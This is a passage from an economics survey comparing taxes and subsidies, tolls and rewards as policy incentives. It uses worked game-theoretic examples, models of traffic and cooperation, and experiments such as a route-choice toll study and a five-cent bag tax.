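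Even people who do respond to a subsidy usually receive more than their costs. The two polluting factories, A and B, cut 100 and 10 tons when the price is $100 a ton. If the city pays that price as a subsidy, it spends $11,000 on cuts that cost the factories $5,500, because it pays for every ton what the most expensive ton costs to cut.

Subsidies can also attract new polluters. Baumol and Oates showed in *The Theory of Environmental Policy* that paying firms in a competitive industry to pollute less can increase total pollution. Suppose making $q$ units costs a factory $50 + q^2/2$, each unit causes a ton of emissions, and buyers want $2000 - 100p$ units at a price of $p$. Without a policy, the price is 10, and 100 factories make 10 units each.

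| Policy | Price | Factories | Output of each | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Tax of 3.2 per ton | 13.2 | 68 | 10 | 680 |
| Subsidy of 3.2 per ton below 10 | 9.2 | 180 | 6 | 1,080 |

With the subsidy, each factory emits 40 percent less. But the subsidy also makes factories more profitable, so new ones open until the price falls enough to remove the extra profit. People buy more at the lower price, and total emissions rise by 8 percent. To match the tax, the planner would have to keep new factories out and keep paying the old ones after they close.

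A subsidy for doing less of something also needs a baseline, the level from which the planner counts the reduction. In 1966, Morton Kamien, Nancy Schwartz and Trenery Dolbear pointed out that firms can benefit from raising that level before the subsidy starts. Suppose the planner in the example announces a five-year subsidy that uses this year's emissions as the baseline. One more ton this year then earns a factory 3.2 in each of the five years, or 16 in all. At a price of 10, a factory does best to make 26 units this year instead of 10. It loses 128 on the extra output and gets back 256 in subsidies.

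A tax on emissions avoids this problem because it starts at zero. For other behavior, the natural starting point may be less obvious. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest cite the economist Edward Lazear's suggestion to use penalties for workers when the best possible performance is easier to define, and rewards when the worst is easier to define.

### Collecting a tax

A subsidy can be easier to run than a tax when the planner could not otherwise observe the behavior, because people who qualify for a subsidy offer proof of what they do, while people who owe a tax have a reason to hide it.

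A planner that keeps the fines has a reason to invent violations, and one that pays rewards has a reason to withhold them. A planner can remove both incentives by making players who break the rule pay those who keep it. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest think fines shared this way suit cartels, where one informer is enough to expose the others. The more members are guilty, the more money is available for the informer.

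A tax also drives firms out of business. In the example above, 32 of the 100 factories close. These closures are part of how the tax works if the factories' products are worth less than they cost to make, including the harm. But if the factories reopen somewhere without the tax, the harm may move with them.

Political resistance depends on who pays. With a tax of $100 a ton, the two factories in the city make the same cuts as under the subsidy, but they also pay $11,000 on the 110 tons they still emit. The tax leaves them $16,500 worse off and the subsidy leaves them $5,500 better off, so they would gain by spending up to $22,000 on lobbying for the subsidy. The legal scholar Brian Galle, whom Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest cite, makes the related argument that well-organized groups may gain more from getting a subsidy for themselves than from having a penalty imposed on others.

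The city could reduce the resistance by returning the $11,000 in equal parts. Factory A would then lose only $500, but B, which finds cuts expensive, would still lose $5,000. If the city instead divided the money according to past emissions and announced this in advance, it would encourage the factories to pollute more beforehand.

Drivers have similar reasons to object to tolls. On Pigou's two roads, nobody gains from the toll until the refund arrives, so drivers will not support it if they do not trust the planner to return the money.

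### Rewards and penalties in populations that imitate success

The costs so far are for players who respond to a policy immediately. If players instead copy whoever is doing well, the planner also has to pay for the transition, and the cheapest policy can change during it.

*First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) studies a large population whose members meet in random groups of five. A cooperator puts 1 into a pool, which is doubled and split equally among the five members. The cooperator gets back 0.4 of that contribution, a net loss of 0.6. The planner spends a fixed budget on each group, either to reward its cooperators or to penalize its defectors.

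Each player's share of the rewards or penalties is larger when fewer players receive them. If money has the same effect in both uses, the planner should therefore reward cooperators until they make up half the population and penalize defectors after that. If penalties are more effective per unit of money, it should switch earlier.

Switching from rewards to penalties reduces the budget the planner needs. With rewards alone, any budget between 0.12 and 0.6 per head leaves a mixture of cooperators and defectors. With penalties alone, the same budgets protect cooperation once it exists but do not start it. Turning a population of defectors into cooperators therefore takes more than 0.6 per head with either policy alone, but only about 0.31 with the combination.

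Penalties are also much cheaper than rewards once cooperation is established. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, getting rid of a single defector cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much with rewards as with penalties, because the planner had to reward everyone who was already cooperating.

Other models fix the size of the incentive per person and let the total spending vary. In *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, Duong, Durbac and Han (2025) add up what the planner spends in a small population from the moment one member tries the other strategy until everybody uses the same strategy again.

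In the prisoner's dilemma, if people imitate success reliably, this total first rises with the size of the reward, falls, then rises again. The simplest case is a population of ten in which cooperating always costs the same amount. If the reward exactly cancels that cost, neither strategy has an advantage, the population stays mixed for a long time, and the planner spends about 283 times the reward. A slightly larger reward costs less overall, about 100 times its size, because cooperation spreads quickly.

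In the stag hunt, the cost rises to a peak, falls sharply and then levels off as cooperators become the majority. In chicken, the cost of rewards keeps rising.

*Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (Duong and Han, 2021) compares rewards with penalties of equal strength. Rewards are cheaper when the incentive is too small to make cooperation in a player's own interest, because few people then cooperate and collect them. Penalties are cheaper once it is large enough to do so.

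How much more rewards cost than penalties depends on where the population starts. If 100 players reliably copy the more successful strategy, spreading cooperation from a single cooperator costs the same with rewards as with penalties, but driving out a single defector costs 99 times as much with rewards. If the two situations are equally common, rewards cost about a fifth more overall. Duong, Durbac and Han instead weight the situations by how often the population cooperates. A strong incentive makes nearly everyone cooperate, so nearly all cases involve a lone defector, and rewards cost close to 99 times as much.

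These totals understate the cost of rewards because they leave out the periods in which everyone cooperates, when a planner would normally have to keep paying cooperators.

*The competitive advantage of institutional reward* (Dong, Sasaki and Zhang, 2019) finds that the best incentive is sensitive to players' mistakes. One reason is that the planner can never stop penalizing if some players keep defecting by accident.

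The planner can also support players who enforce cooperation themselves. In simulations of neighbors on a grid, *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) compares support for players who punish defectors with support for players who reward cooperators. Supporting the punishers consistently led to more cooperation than supporting the rewarders, and paying ordinary cooperators as well added nothing.

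Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, ask whether rewards or penalties leave the population better off after subtracting the planner's spending. They find that the best incentive is either zero or close to the minimum that makes cooperation worthwhile. In most cases, rewards do better than equally strong penalties. With 100 players and equally efficient instruments, rewards do better if at least 9 cents of each dollar spent reaches the cooperators.

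Rewards do so well here because of how Nguyen and colleagues model penalties. The planner spends money to penalize a defector, the defector loses money too, and nobody receives it, which describes prison better than a tax. When a planner fines a defector and keeps or refunds the money, someone else gains what the defector loses, and only the cost of collecting the fine is lost.

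## How much efficiency each can reach under the same limit

Most planners work within a limit, such as a fixed budget or the highest tax rate voters will accept. Under the same limit, a subsidy sometimes achieves more efficiency than a tax and sometimes less, depending on how the planner measures the limit and how much it knows about the players.

### What a small budget can do

*Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games*, by Jianfeng Zhang, describes a game in which a small payment makes a large difference. Each player can cooperate or choose one of two selfish strategies, X and Y.

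| No payments | B cooperates | B: X | B: Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 100, 100 | 0, 102 | 0, 102 |
| A: X | 102, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A: Y | 102, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Both players choosing X is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Y. The better one has a total payoff of 4, which is 2 percent of the 200 the players would get by cooperating.

To turn an outcome into an equilibrium, a planner with an outside budget must pay each player as much as that player could gain by deviating from it, as in Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula.

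| Outcome | Total payoff | A's gain from leaving | B's gain from leaving | Cost to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 200 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A cooperates, B chooses X | 102 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A cooperates, B chooses Y | 102 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A chooses X, B cooperates | 102 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A chooses Y, B cooperates | 102 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both choose Y | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both choose X | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

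In the remaining two outcomes, one player chooses X, the other chooses Y and both get nothing.

A planner with less than 1 to spend cannot create a better equilibrium. With a budget of 1, it can pay A to cooperate while B chooses X, or pay B to cooperate while A chooses Y. Either way, the total payoff is 102, not counting the planner's payment, so efficiency rises to 51 percent. The cooperator ends up with only 1 and the other player with 102. With a budget of 4, the planner can pay each player 2 for mutual cooperation, which raises efficiency to 100 percent.

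Efficiency rises in jumps because the game has only nine outcomes, each with its own price. More money helps only if it is enough to buy a better outcome, so a budget of 3.99 achieves no more than a budget of 1. Jianfeng Zhang proves that efficiency never falls as the budget grows, and that it jumps exactly at the threshold because an indifferent player has no reason to leave.

A planner with several projects should therefore look for thresholds it can reach with little spending. If it has 4 to spend on four copies of this game, spending 1 on each raises each copy's total payoff by 98, or 392 in all. Spending all 4 on one copy adds only 196.

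The subsidy can pay for itself. Suppose the government already taxes incomes at 5 percent. When both players choose Y, they keep 2.85 and 0.95, and the government collects 0.2. If it pays each player 2 for mutual cooperation, each ends up with 97, and the government collects 10, pays out 4 and keeps 6.

### Raising the money from the players

The planner can also do without an outside budget. Suppose it taxes every payoff at a rate $\theta$ and uses the revenue as follows:

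- If both players cooperate, each gets back what they paid.
- If only one cooperates, that player gets all the revenue.
- If neither cooperates, the planner keeps the revenue.

| Tax at rate $\theta$ | B cooperates | B: X | B: Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 100, 100 | $102\theta$, $102(1-\theta)$ | $102\theta$, $102(1-\theta)$ |
| A: X | $102(1-\theta)$, $102\theta$ | $1-\theta$, $2(1-\theta)$ | 0, 0 |
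| A: Y | $102(1-\theta)$, $102\theta$ | 0, 0 | $3(1-\theta)$, $1-\theta$ |

If B chooses X, A is willing to cooperate alone when $102\theta \ge 1-\theta$, so the rate must be at least 1/103. The total payoff before tax is then 102, or 51 percent of the best possible. If B cooperates, A is willing to cooperate too when $102(1-\theta) \le 100$, so the rate must be at least 1/51. At that rate, efficiency reaches 100 percent.

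At a rate of 1/51, the tax raises 200/51 when both players cooperate, or about 3.92, which is close to the budget of 4. The planner returns all of it, so each player still ends up with 100 and the planner spends nothing of its own. A player who defected would pay 2 in tax, the whole gain from defecting, and get nothing back.

The tax also removes the old equilibria once the rate is above 1/103. Suppose both players choose X and the rate is 1/51, so A keeps 0.98 after tax. If A started to cooperate, B's income would rise from 2 to 102, and A would receive the tax of 2 on that income. The planner collects almost nothing while both players are selfish, but a player who starts to cooperate creates the income that funds the reward. B would leave the equilibrium in which both choose Y for the same reason. Above 1/51, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

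By contrast, a subsidy of 2 to each player for mutual cooperation leaves both old equilibria in place. If both players choose X, neither gains by cooperating alone, because the subsidy goes only to two cooperators. The planner can fix this with off-path promises of slightly more than 3 to A and slightly more than 2 to B for cooperating alone, while paying each of them slightly more than 2 if both cooperate. Cooperation is then dominant for both players. The planner owes at most slightly more than 4 in any outcome, so the extra promises do not enlarge the budget.

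A budget slightly above 1 is enough to remove the old equilibria if the planner offers it to anyone who cooperates alone. The only equilibria in which no player randomizes are then the two outcomes that cost 1 in the table.

The tax rate the planner needs depends on how it returns the money. If it splits all revenue equally between the players, a defector gets half of their own tax back, so the rate must be 2/51 instead of 1/51. If it gives each player the tax that the other one paid, as Gao's scheme in effect does with two players, 1/51 is enough. This rule is also simpler because the planner does not have to judge which outcomes deserve a reward.

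A higher tax rate may reduce what players produce. Jianfeng Zhang considers a version of the game in which all payoffs shrink as the rate rises. The best rate is then exactly 1/51, because a higher rate lowers payoffs without improving anyone's choices.

Penalties can also achieve less when the planner can observe less. In another of Jianfeng Zhang's examples, two players get 100 each, and either could raise both payoffs to 101 by switching strategies. That outcome would not last, because the other player could then take 103 and leave the first with 2. A planner that can impose fines of up to 1 in total can keep both players at 100 by fining whoever switches first, which secures 99 percent of the best total. But if the planner sees only incomes, it cannot tell who switched, since both players have 101 either way. It would have to fine each player 1, which exceeds its total limit, so efficiency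 stays at 52 percent.

### Capped tolls and subsidies

Roads have many drivers who each have a small effect on traffic, so total delay usually falls smoothly as a toll or subsidy grows. Ferguson and colleagues compare the two under a cap set as a share of each road's delay. With a cap of 1/2, a road that takes an hour can have a toll or subsidy worth up to half an hour. A cap on tolls may keep people from avoiding the roads altogether, and a cap on subsidies limits spending.

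They prove that if all drivers respond to money in the same, known way, the best subsidy on any network is at least as good as the best toll under the same cap. The subsidy is strictly better if every optimal subsidy reaches the cap.

The proof uses the rescaling of costs described earlier, which turns tolls into subsidies without changing anyone's route. Let $\beta$ be the cap and $l$ the delay on a road. With a toll, a driver's cost of using the road is between $l$ and $(1+\beta)l$. With a subsidy, it is between $(1-\beta)l$ and $l$. Now take any set of tolls within a cap below 1 and multiply all costs by $1-\beta$. The new costs are between

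$$(1-\beta)\,l \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\beta^2)\,l$$

which is within the range that subsidies can reach. Some set of subsidies within the cap therefore produces the same traffic as the tolls. For caps of 1 or more, multiplying by $1/(1+\beta)$ does the same.

Under the same cap $\beta$, a subsidy can change the relative cost of two roads more than a toll can. A toll on one road can raise its cost relative to the other's by a factor of up to $1+\beta$, while a subsidy on the other road can do so by a factor of up to $1/(1-\beta)$. With a cap of 1/2, these factors are 1.5 and 2, so a subsidy capped at 1/2 can change relative costs as much as a toll capped at 1.

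If delays rise linearly with traffic, the delay on each road is $ax+b$, where $x$ is the traffic and $b$ is the delay when the road is empty. The best capped toll charges for the part that depends on traffic, $\beta a x$, and the best capped subsidy pays for the fixed part, $\beta b$. Full efficiency requires a cap of $\beta = 1$ for tolls but only $\beta = 1/2$ for subsidies. The table gives the price of anarchy over all networks with linear delays.

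| Cap, as a share of delay | Best toll | Best subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 0.1 | 1.254 | 1.246 |
| 0.25 | 1.164 | 1.125 |
| 0.4 | 1.099 | 1.029 |
| 0.5 | 1.067 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.016 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A variant of Pigou's example attains the worst case for a toll capped at 1/2. Suppose the fast road takes $x$ hours, as before, but the slow road takes an hour and a half. The efficient split puts a quarter of the drivers on the slow road. If everyone takes the fast road, it takes an hour, and the highest toll the cap allows is worth half an hour. Drivers are then indifferent between the two roads, so nobody has a reason to leave the fast one. Under the same cap, a subsidy on the slow road can be worth up to 45 minutes, which makes that road equivalent to one that takes 45 minutes. Drivers then leave the fast road until it also takes 45 minutes, which happens when a quarter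 have left.

This advantage depends on measuring the cap as a share of each road's delay. On Pigou's original roads, the efficient toll and the efficient subsidy are both worth half an hour. The toll is 100 percent of the fast road's half-hour delay, while the subsidy is 50 percent of the slow road's one-hour delay.

The gap grows when the fast road takes $x^{10}$ hours. The toll on the fast road and the subsidy on the slow road are then each worth about 55 minutes, but the toll is ten times the fast road's delay, while the subsidy is 10/11 of the slow road's delay. If the cap were a fixed sum of money, neither instrument would have an advantage on these roads.

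Ferguson and colleagues chose a proportional cap partly because a planner can apply it to a road without knowing the rest of the network. The cap limits the size of the payments regardless of who pays, so a planner that spends up to the cap on subsidies is financially worse off than one that collects the same amount in tolls.

*The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden) extends the result to small numbers of drivers. The rescaling argument still works because rescaling leaves every equilibrium unchanged. In the paper's example, ten drivers choose between a road that takes $x/10$ hours with $x$ drivers and one that always takes an hour. Without payments, all ten can end up on the first road, for a total travel time of 10 hours. The lowest possible total is 7.5 hours, with five drivers on each road. A subsidy of slightly less than half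 an hour on the second road achieves this, and so does a toll of slightly less than $x/10$ hours on the first.

### Drivers who respond differently

The results so far assume that the planner knows how strongly drivers respond to money. Suppose it knows only that the true response is between half and twice what it expects. All the schemes in the table below put half the drivers on each of Pigou's roads if drivers respond as expected, but their results differ if drivers respond more weakly or more strongly. Payments are in hours, and $x$ is the share of drivers on the fast road.

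| Fast road | Slow road | Share on fast road, response half as strong | Share on fast road, response twice as strong | Worse of the two total delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | Subsidy of 0.5 | 75% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Toll of $x$ | No payment | 67% | 33% | 0.78 |
| Toll of $3x$ | Toll of 1 | 60% | 43% | 0.76 |
| Toll of $19x$ | Toll of 9 | 52% | 49% | 0.75 |

With the subsidy, drivers who respond twice as strongly value the payment at a full hour, so they all take the slow road and total delay is as high as with no payments. With the largest tolls, the uncertainty hardly matters, because the tolls are so much larger than the delays that almost everyone compares only the tolls, and these are equal when traffic is nearly efficient.

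Ferguson and colleagues prove in general that, if delays are convex, tolls can bring the price of anarchy as close to 1 as the planner likes, no matter how drivers differ within known bounds. The planner does this by charging a large multiple of each road's marginal cost.

The result is more useful in theory than in practice. In the last row of the table, drivers pay the equivalent of more than nine hours for a trip of at most an hour. The model does not let them stay home, though in reality many would.

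Large subsidies do not solve the problem in the same way. Subsidies would have to be much larger than the delays to make differences between drivers unimportant, and everyone would then take the route with the largest subsidy. This is efficient only if roads with higher marginal costs have smaller subsidies.

Ferguson and colleagues conclude that no subsidy, however large, can guarantee full efficiency if the planner sets it from each road's delay alone, without knowing the network. One road is equivalent to two roads in a row that each have half its delay, so each half must have half the subsidy. But each half also has half the marginal cost, which means it should have a larger subsidy. Tolls avoid this conflict because both considerations call for half the toll.

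A planner that knows the network and has no cap can get around this. On Pigou's roads, it could pay drivers the equivalent of $20-19x$ hours on the fast road and 11 on the slow one. Each payment is 20 hours minus the toll in a scheme that charges $19x$ on the fast road and 9 on the slow one. Every trip uses exactly one road, so drivers would make the same choices as under those tolls. But each driver would receive the equivalent of more than ten hours. On a network where some routes use more roads than others, adding a fixed sum to the payment on every road would reward detours.

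In the network discussed earlier, where two groups of drivers respond differently to money, total travel time is 1.465 times the minimum without payments. The toll cuts this ratio to 1.04. The subsidy cuts it only to 1.32 according to Ferguson and colleagues' figures, or about 1.35 according to their formula.

The instruments therefore have opposite strengths, and the size of the cap determines which one gives the better guarantee. Ferguson and colleagues work this out for parallel roads with linear delays, all of which carry some traffic even without payments. If drivers' responses range from half to twice what the planner expects, the guarantees on the price of anarchy are:

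| Cap, as a share of delay | Best toll | Best subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

The subsidy is better than the toll when the cap is below 1/2, and worse when it is above. Raising the cap beyond 0.4 does not improve the subsidy, because a larger subsidy would overcorrect the behavior of the most responsive drivers. If responses could range from a quarter to four times what the planner expects, the cap at which the two perform equally well would fall to 1/4.

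The same trade-off appears with few drivers. Ferguson and colleagues calculated the best toll and subsidy for linear delays under a cap of 0.3, assuming drivers respond to money to a given degree, and then made all drivers more responsive. The subsidy gave the better guarantee when drivers responded about as much as the planner expected. As drivers became more responsive, the subsidy's guarantee worsened much faster than the toll's.

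### Paying people to use a shared good

Babaioff and colleagues prove that negative taxes never help in their model of driving and taking the bus, which seems to contradict the case for subsidies. For any continuous tax that pays users at some levels of use, replacing those payments with zero gives a guarantee at least as good, whatever people's preferences are.

Suppose the road is free and 60 percent of people drive in equilibrium. The other 40 percent must not mind the bus at all, because anyone who minded it would drive. If the planner paid drivers, some of that 40 percent would start driving, which would add to the harm without saving anyone any inconvenience. The equilibrium with payments is therefore at least as bad as the one without them.

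The lemma concerns payments to people who use the harmful good. On Pigou's roads, by contrast, the best subsidy goes to drivers who take the slow road instead of the crowded one. The counterpart in Babaioff and colleagues' model would be a subsidy for bus passengers. It would have the same equilibria as an equal tax on driving, so a constant bus subsidy could replace the constant tax that has the best guarantee. The lemma is therefore no argument against a bus subsidy.

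Subsidies have no advantage over taxes in this model because it has no cap. On roads, subsidies do better than tolls only when a cap keeps the toll below its best level. Without a cap, both reach full efficiency if delays are linear and all drivers respond as expected.

The comparison also depends on demand. Babaioff and colleagues look for taxes that work whatever the demand. Ferguson and colleagues fix the number of drivers and don't let them stay home, which hides a drawback of the subsidy. Suppose some people near Pigou's roads think a trip is worth 48 minutes of their time. Under the toll, a trip is equivalent to an hour of travel, so they stay home. With the subsidy, it is equivalent to half an hour, so they travel. They take the slow road, which takes an hour, and society loses 12 minutes on each trip.

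The results also depend on which equilibrium is used to measure efficiency. Babaioff and colleagues judge a tax by its worst equilibrium. If they used the best one, the Pigouvian tax would always be fully efficient in their model. Jianfeng Zhang judges a game by its best equilibrium, because a planner can announce which equilibrium it prefers, and no player gains by deviating if the others follow the announcement. No other equilibrium is better for every player, so at least some will welcome it.

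In Jianfeng Zhang's game, the ranking depends on which equilibrium is used to measure efficiency. In the best equilibrium, paying each player 2 for mutual cooperation and taxing incomes at slightly above 1/51 are both fully efficient. Under the subsidy, however, the players can still remain at the equilibrium where both choose X, which gives them only 1.5 percent of the best total. The tax eliminates that equilibrium.

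## Results from experiments and from policy

Theoretical guarantees depend on how people respond to money, which experiments can test. Laboratory experimenters set the payoffs, so they can calculate the efficient outcome and measure how close players come to it. Outside the laboratory, researchers can often show that a tax or subsidy changed what people did, but showing that it left them better off is much harder. A toll may clear a road, for example, but traffic counts do not measure how much people valued the trips they gave up.

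### Tolls in the laboratory

Hartman (2009), in *A Route Choice Experiment with an Efficient Toll*, tested a version of Pigou's two roads. In each round, a group of 18 people chose between a highway that always took 20 minutes and a bridge that took 9 minutes plus one minute for each person on it. The trips were hypothetical, but each minute cost a player 10 points, and 50 points were worth $1. Ten groups, one with only 17 players, played 20 rounds without a toll and then 20 rounds with a bridge toll of 60 points, equivalent to six minutes.

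Without a toll, people should join the bridge until 11 of them use it, when crossing takes 20 minutes, the same as the highway. Total travel time is lowest with five or six people on the bridge. A toll worth six minutes should reduce the number to five, since the 14-minute bridge trip plus the toll is then equivalent to the 20-minute highway trip.

| | No toll | Toll |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted number on the bridge | 11 | 5 |
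| Average number on the bridge | 10.88 | 5.65 |
| Average travel time, in minutes | 20.20 | 18.51 |
| Excess over the lowest possible time | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with the lowest possible time | 2% | 48.5% |

The toll eliminated about nine tenths of the avoidable travel time. Without the toll, the average trip took slightly longer than 20 minutes, so the players would have saved time if there had been no bridge. This happened because the number of players on the bridge kept fluctuating around 11. One group had exactly 11 there in the third round, but in the fourth, two left and six others joined, which lengthened the trip to 24 minutes. Hartman cites an earlier experiment by Reinhard Selten and colleagues, who found the same pattern on two roads that both clog. Average traffic was close to the equilibrium, but traffic in individual rounds was not, and players who often switched roads tended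 to earn less.

The toll saved time, but the players did not end up with more points. By Hartman's averages, each player lost about 204 points per round to time and tolls combined, compared with 202 without the toll. Theory predicts that tolls without refunds will not leave players better off when delays rise linearly with traffic. Refunding the revenue equally would have reduced the loss to 185 points.

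The main weakness of the design is that the toll always came second, after the players had practiced for 20 rounds. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the result, because without a toll the equilibrium stays at 11 no matter how experienced the players are. The experiment also leaves out much of what makes real tolls hard to set. All players valued time equally, they all had to travel, and Hartman could calculate the right toll in advance.

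Lu (2025), in *Persuade or Price?*, studied a case in which no single tax rate is always right. Groups of five chose between a shared resource that loses value as more people use it and an alternative whose value depends on whether conditions are good or bad. The players did not know the conditions when they chose. In good conditions nobody should use the shared resource, and in bad conditions two people should. Without any intervention, on average, about 1.9 of the five used it in either case.

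A fixed tax on the shared resource reduced its use whatever the conditions. This was an improvement in good conditions, but in bad conditions the tax cut the number of users per group from two, which was already efficient, to about 1.4. Lu argues that the fairer benchmark is one user, the best number for a group that cannot see the conditions, and calculates that the tax moved players 62 percent of the way there. Overall, the tax raised players' total payoff.

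Lu also tested a planner who knew the conditions and sent each player a private recommendation instead of charging a tax. Players followed 75 percent of these recommendations, but the result was worse than with no intervention. In bad conditions, the number of users rose from 1.7 to 2.5. Some players could be certain from their recommendation that conditions were bad, while others were left unsure. About 27 percent of the unsure players used the shared resource against the advice, apparently expecting the others to obey and leave it uncrowded.

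In both of Lu's treatments, groups first played without an intervention, so practice could again have affected the results. The advice also took a particular form, and other kinds of information may work better. Lu cites an experiment by Delaney and Jacobson in which money and feedback about past outcomes each reduced overuse, and the two together reduced it most.

### Bonuses that end a coordination failure

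In the stag hunt, a planner has to move players from one equilibrium to another. Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested whether bonuses can do this. Four people play the employees of a firm whose output depends on whoever makes the least effort, as on an assembly line. Each chooses 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours of effort and earns

$$200 - 5E_i + B\,\min_j E_j$$

points, where $E_i$ is the employee's own effort, $\min_j E_j$ is the lowest effort in the group and $B$ is the bonus rate. Any effort level that all four choose is an equilibrium. An employee who works harder than the others pays for the extra effort and gets nothing for it, and one who works less brings down everybody's bonus, including their own.

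All groups started with a bonus rate of 6. At that rate, an employee who raises their effort from 0 to 10 hours loses 50 points and gets 60 back only if the other three do the same, so raising effort is worthwhile only if the chance that they all do is above 5/6, or 83 percent. At a bonus rate of 14, the employee gets 140 points back, so a chance of 36 percent is enough.

In the 2004 working paper, Brandts and Cooper report on 58 groups in Barcelona and Cleveland that each stayed together for 30 rounds. By the tenth round, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of them. The bonus rate then rose to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 groups and stayed at 6 in the other ten. Of the 38 groups that were at zero when their bonus rose, 15 had all four members working 40 hours by the twentieth round, and 11 were still at zero. Where the bonus stayed at 6, the lowest effort did not rise.

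A larger increase did not help more. Among the groups that started at zero, 7 of 24 reached full effort with a bonus rate of 14, compared with 8 of 14 with a rate of 8 or 10. Brandts and Cooper argue that the employees already knew they would all be better off working harder and needed a signal to start at the same time, which an announced increase of any size provides. In support of this, they find that groups tended to do better in the end when more members raised their effort by at least 20 hours as soon as the bonus rose. They have no firm explanation for why the largest bonus did worst.

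The bonus only moves money from the firm to its employees. Together they earn 900 points if nobody makes an effort and 2,500 if everyone works 40 hours, whatever the bonus rate. But when everyone works 40 hours, the firm's profit is 260 points with a bonus rate of 14 and 1,220 with a rate of 8, so the firm gains much more if a small increase in the rate is enough to get everyone to do so.

More effort does not always raise the total. When the experimenters announced the unchanged rate of 6 before the eleventh round, average effort in those groups still rose from 9 to 16 hours. But the lowest effort did not rise, so the extra work was wasted, and the employees gave up within a few rounds.

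In the last ten rounds, the experimenters cut the bonus rate for some groups that had spent ten rounds at 14. In groups cut to 10, the average lowest effort rose slightly. In groups cut to 6, it fell sharply but stayed above its level in the first ten rounds. According to the published abstract, reducing the incentive has little effect once a group has coordinated.

That conclusion is more convincing for the smaller cut, which left a stronger incentive than the one the groups had started with. Only the cut to 6 restored the original game. Eight of the ten groups that faced it were above zero before the cut. Four of these ended the experiment at the same level, and four ended lower. Groups usually slipped back after one employee worked less and others followed. In two groups, the others maintained their effort, and the employee who had worked less increased their effort again.

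Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007), in *Solving coordination failure with “all-or-none” group-level incentives*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with the same kind of game. They let groups settle on the inefficient equilibrium, then introduced temporary rewards or penalties of a fixed size, some large and some nominal. Both improved coordination while they were in place, but groups tended to return to the inefficient outcome once they ended.

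These experiments only partly support the case for temporary taxes and subsidies. Even modest payments moved many groups, but the evidence is mixed on whether groups stay at the good equilibrium after the payments end, even though it was still available to all of them. The groups also had an easier task than a whole market would, because each had only four players, who always played together. Brandts and Cooper showed players what everyone in their group had chosen, and they report that in related experiments bonuses turned groups around much less often when players saw only the lowest effort.

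### Rewards and penalties from other players

In *The Carrot or the Stick* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund 2003), the players, rather than a planner, pay for rewards and penalties. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide $2.40 with another, the responder. The responder can then spend money to raise the proposer's earnings in one treatment, to lower them in another, and to do either in a third. In a fourth, the responder can do neither. The experiment never pairs the same two people twice, so a responder cannot hope to gain from a proposer's better behavior later.

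Many responders were willing to pay for both rewards and penalties. Rewards alone did little to make proposers more cooperative, penalties alone did somewhat more, and having both available had a very large effect. How often responders chose to reward also depended on whether they could punish.

This is weak evidence against subsidies from a planner. A planner can commit to a payment, but a proposer has to guess whether a stranger will pay for a reward with no selfish reason to do so. The players in Hamman and colleagues' experiment knew that the experimenter would pay, and the rewards worked while they lasted. The experiment with proposers bears more directly on schemes that rely on people to enforce cooperation among themselves, and it suggests that rewards and penalties complement each other in those schemes.

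### A five-cent tax and a five-cent bonus

Treating equal taxes and subsidies as equivalent assumes that people respond as strongly to a loss as to an equal gain. In *Can Small Incentives Have Large Effects?*, Homonoff (2018) tested this assumption with shopping bags in and around Washington, DC. Montgomery County, Maryland, introduced a five-cent tax on each disposable bag on January 1, 2012. Some grocery chains in the area already paid customers five cents for each reusable bag they used. Under both policies, a customer who brings a bag is five cents better off than one who takes a disposable bag.

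Researchers stood at the exits of 16 grocery stores a few months before and after the tax began and recorded which bags 16,251 customers used. Eight stores were in Montgomery County. The other eight were in Washington, which had taxed bags since 2010, and in Arlington County, Virginia, which had no tax. Researchers could compare Montgomery County with these two places to see whether bag use was changing for other reasons.

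| Customers using a disposable bag | Before January 2012 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Montgomery County, new tax | 82% | 40% |
| Arlington County, no tax | 82% | 81% |
| Washington, tax since 2010 | 45% | 46% |

Homonoff estimates that the tax reduced the share of customers using disposable bags by 42 percentage points. The share bringing reusable bags rose by 33 points, and the share using no bag rose by 11. The number of disposable bags per trip fell by about one, or roughly half. The effect seems to last, because bag use in Washington was still low two years after its tax began. Studies of similar charges in Chicago and in Richmond, California, found reductions of 33 and 35 points.

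The bonus had almost no effect. In stores that offered it, 82 percent of customers used a disposable bag, compared with 84 percent in stores that offered nothing.

The evidence on the bonus is weaker than that on the tax because the stores had introduced the bonus before the study began. Homonoff could only compare different stores at the same time, and their customers may have differed. To limit this problem, the researchers chose stores of similar size in similar neighborhoods, most of them within ten minutes' walk of a store with the other policy. Homonoff also considers the assumption most favorable to the bonus, that every customer in the bonus stores would otherwise have taken a disposable bag. The bonus would then account for the 18 percent who did not, which is still less than half the effect of the tax.

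Homonoff explains the difference mainly by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Suppose that bringing a bag is a nuisance equivalent to $c$ cents. With a bonus of $x$ cents, a customer brings one if

$$c < x$$

With a tax of $x$ cents, the customer brings one if

$$c < \alpha x$$

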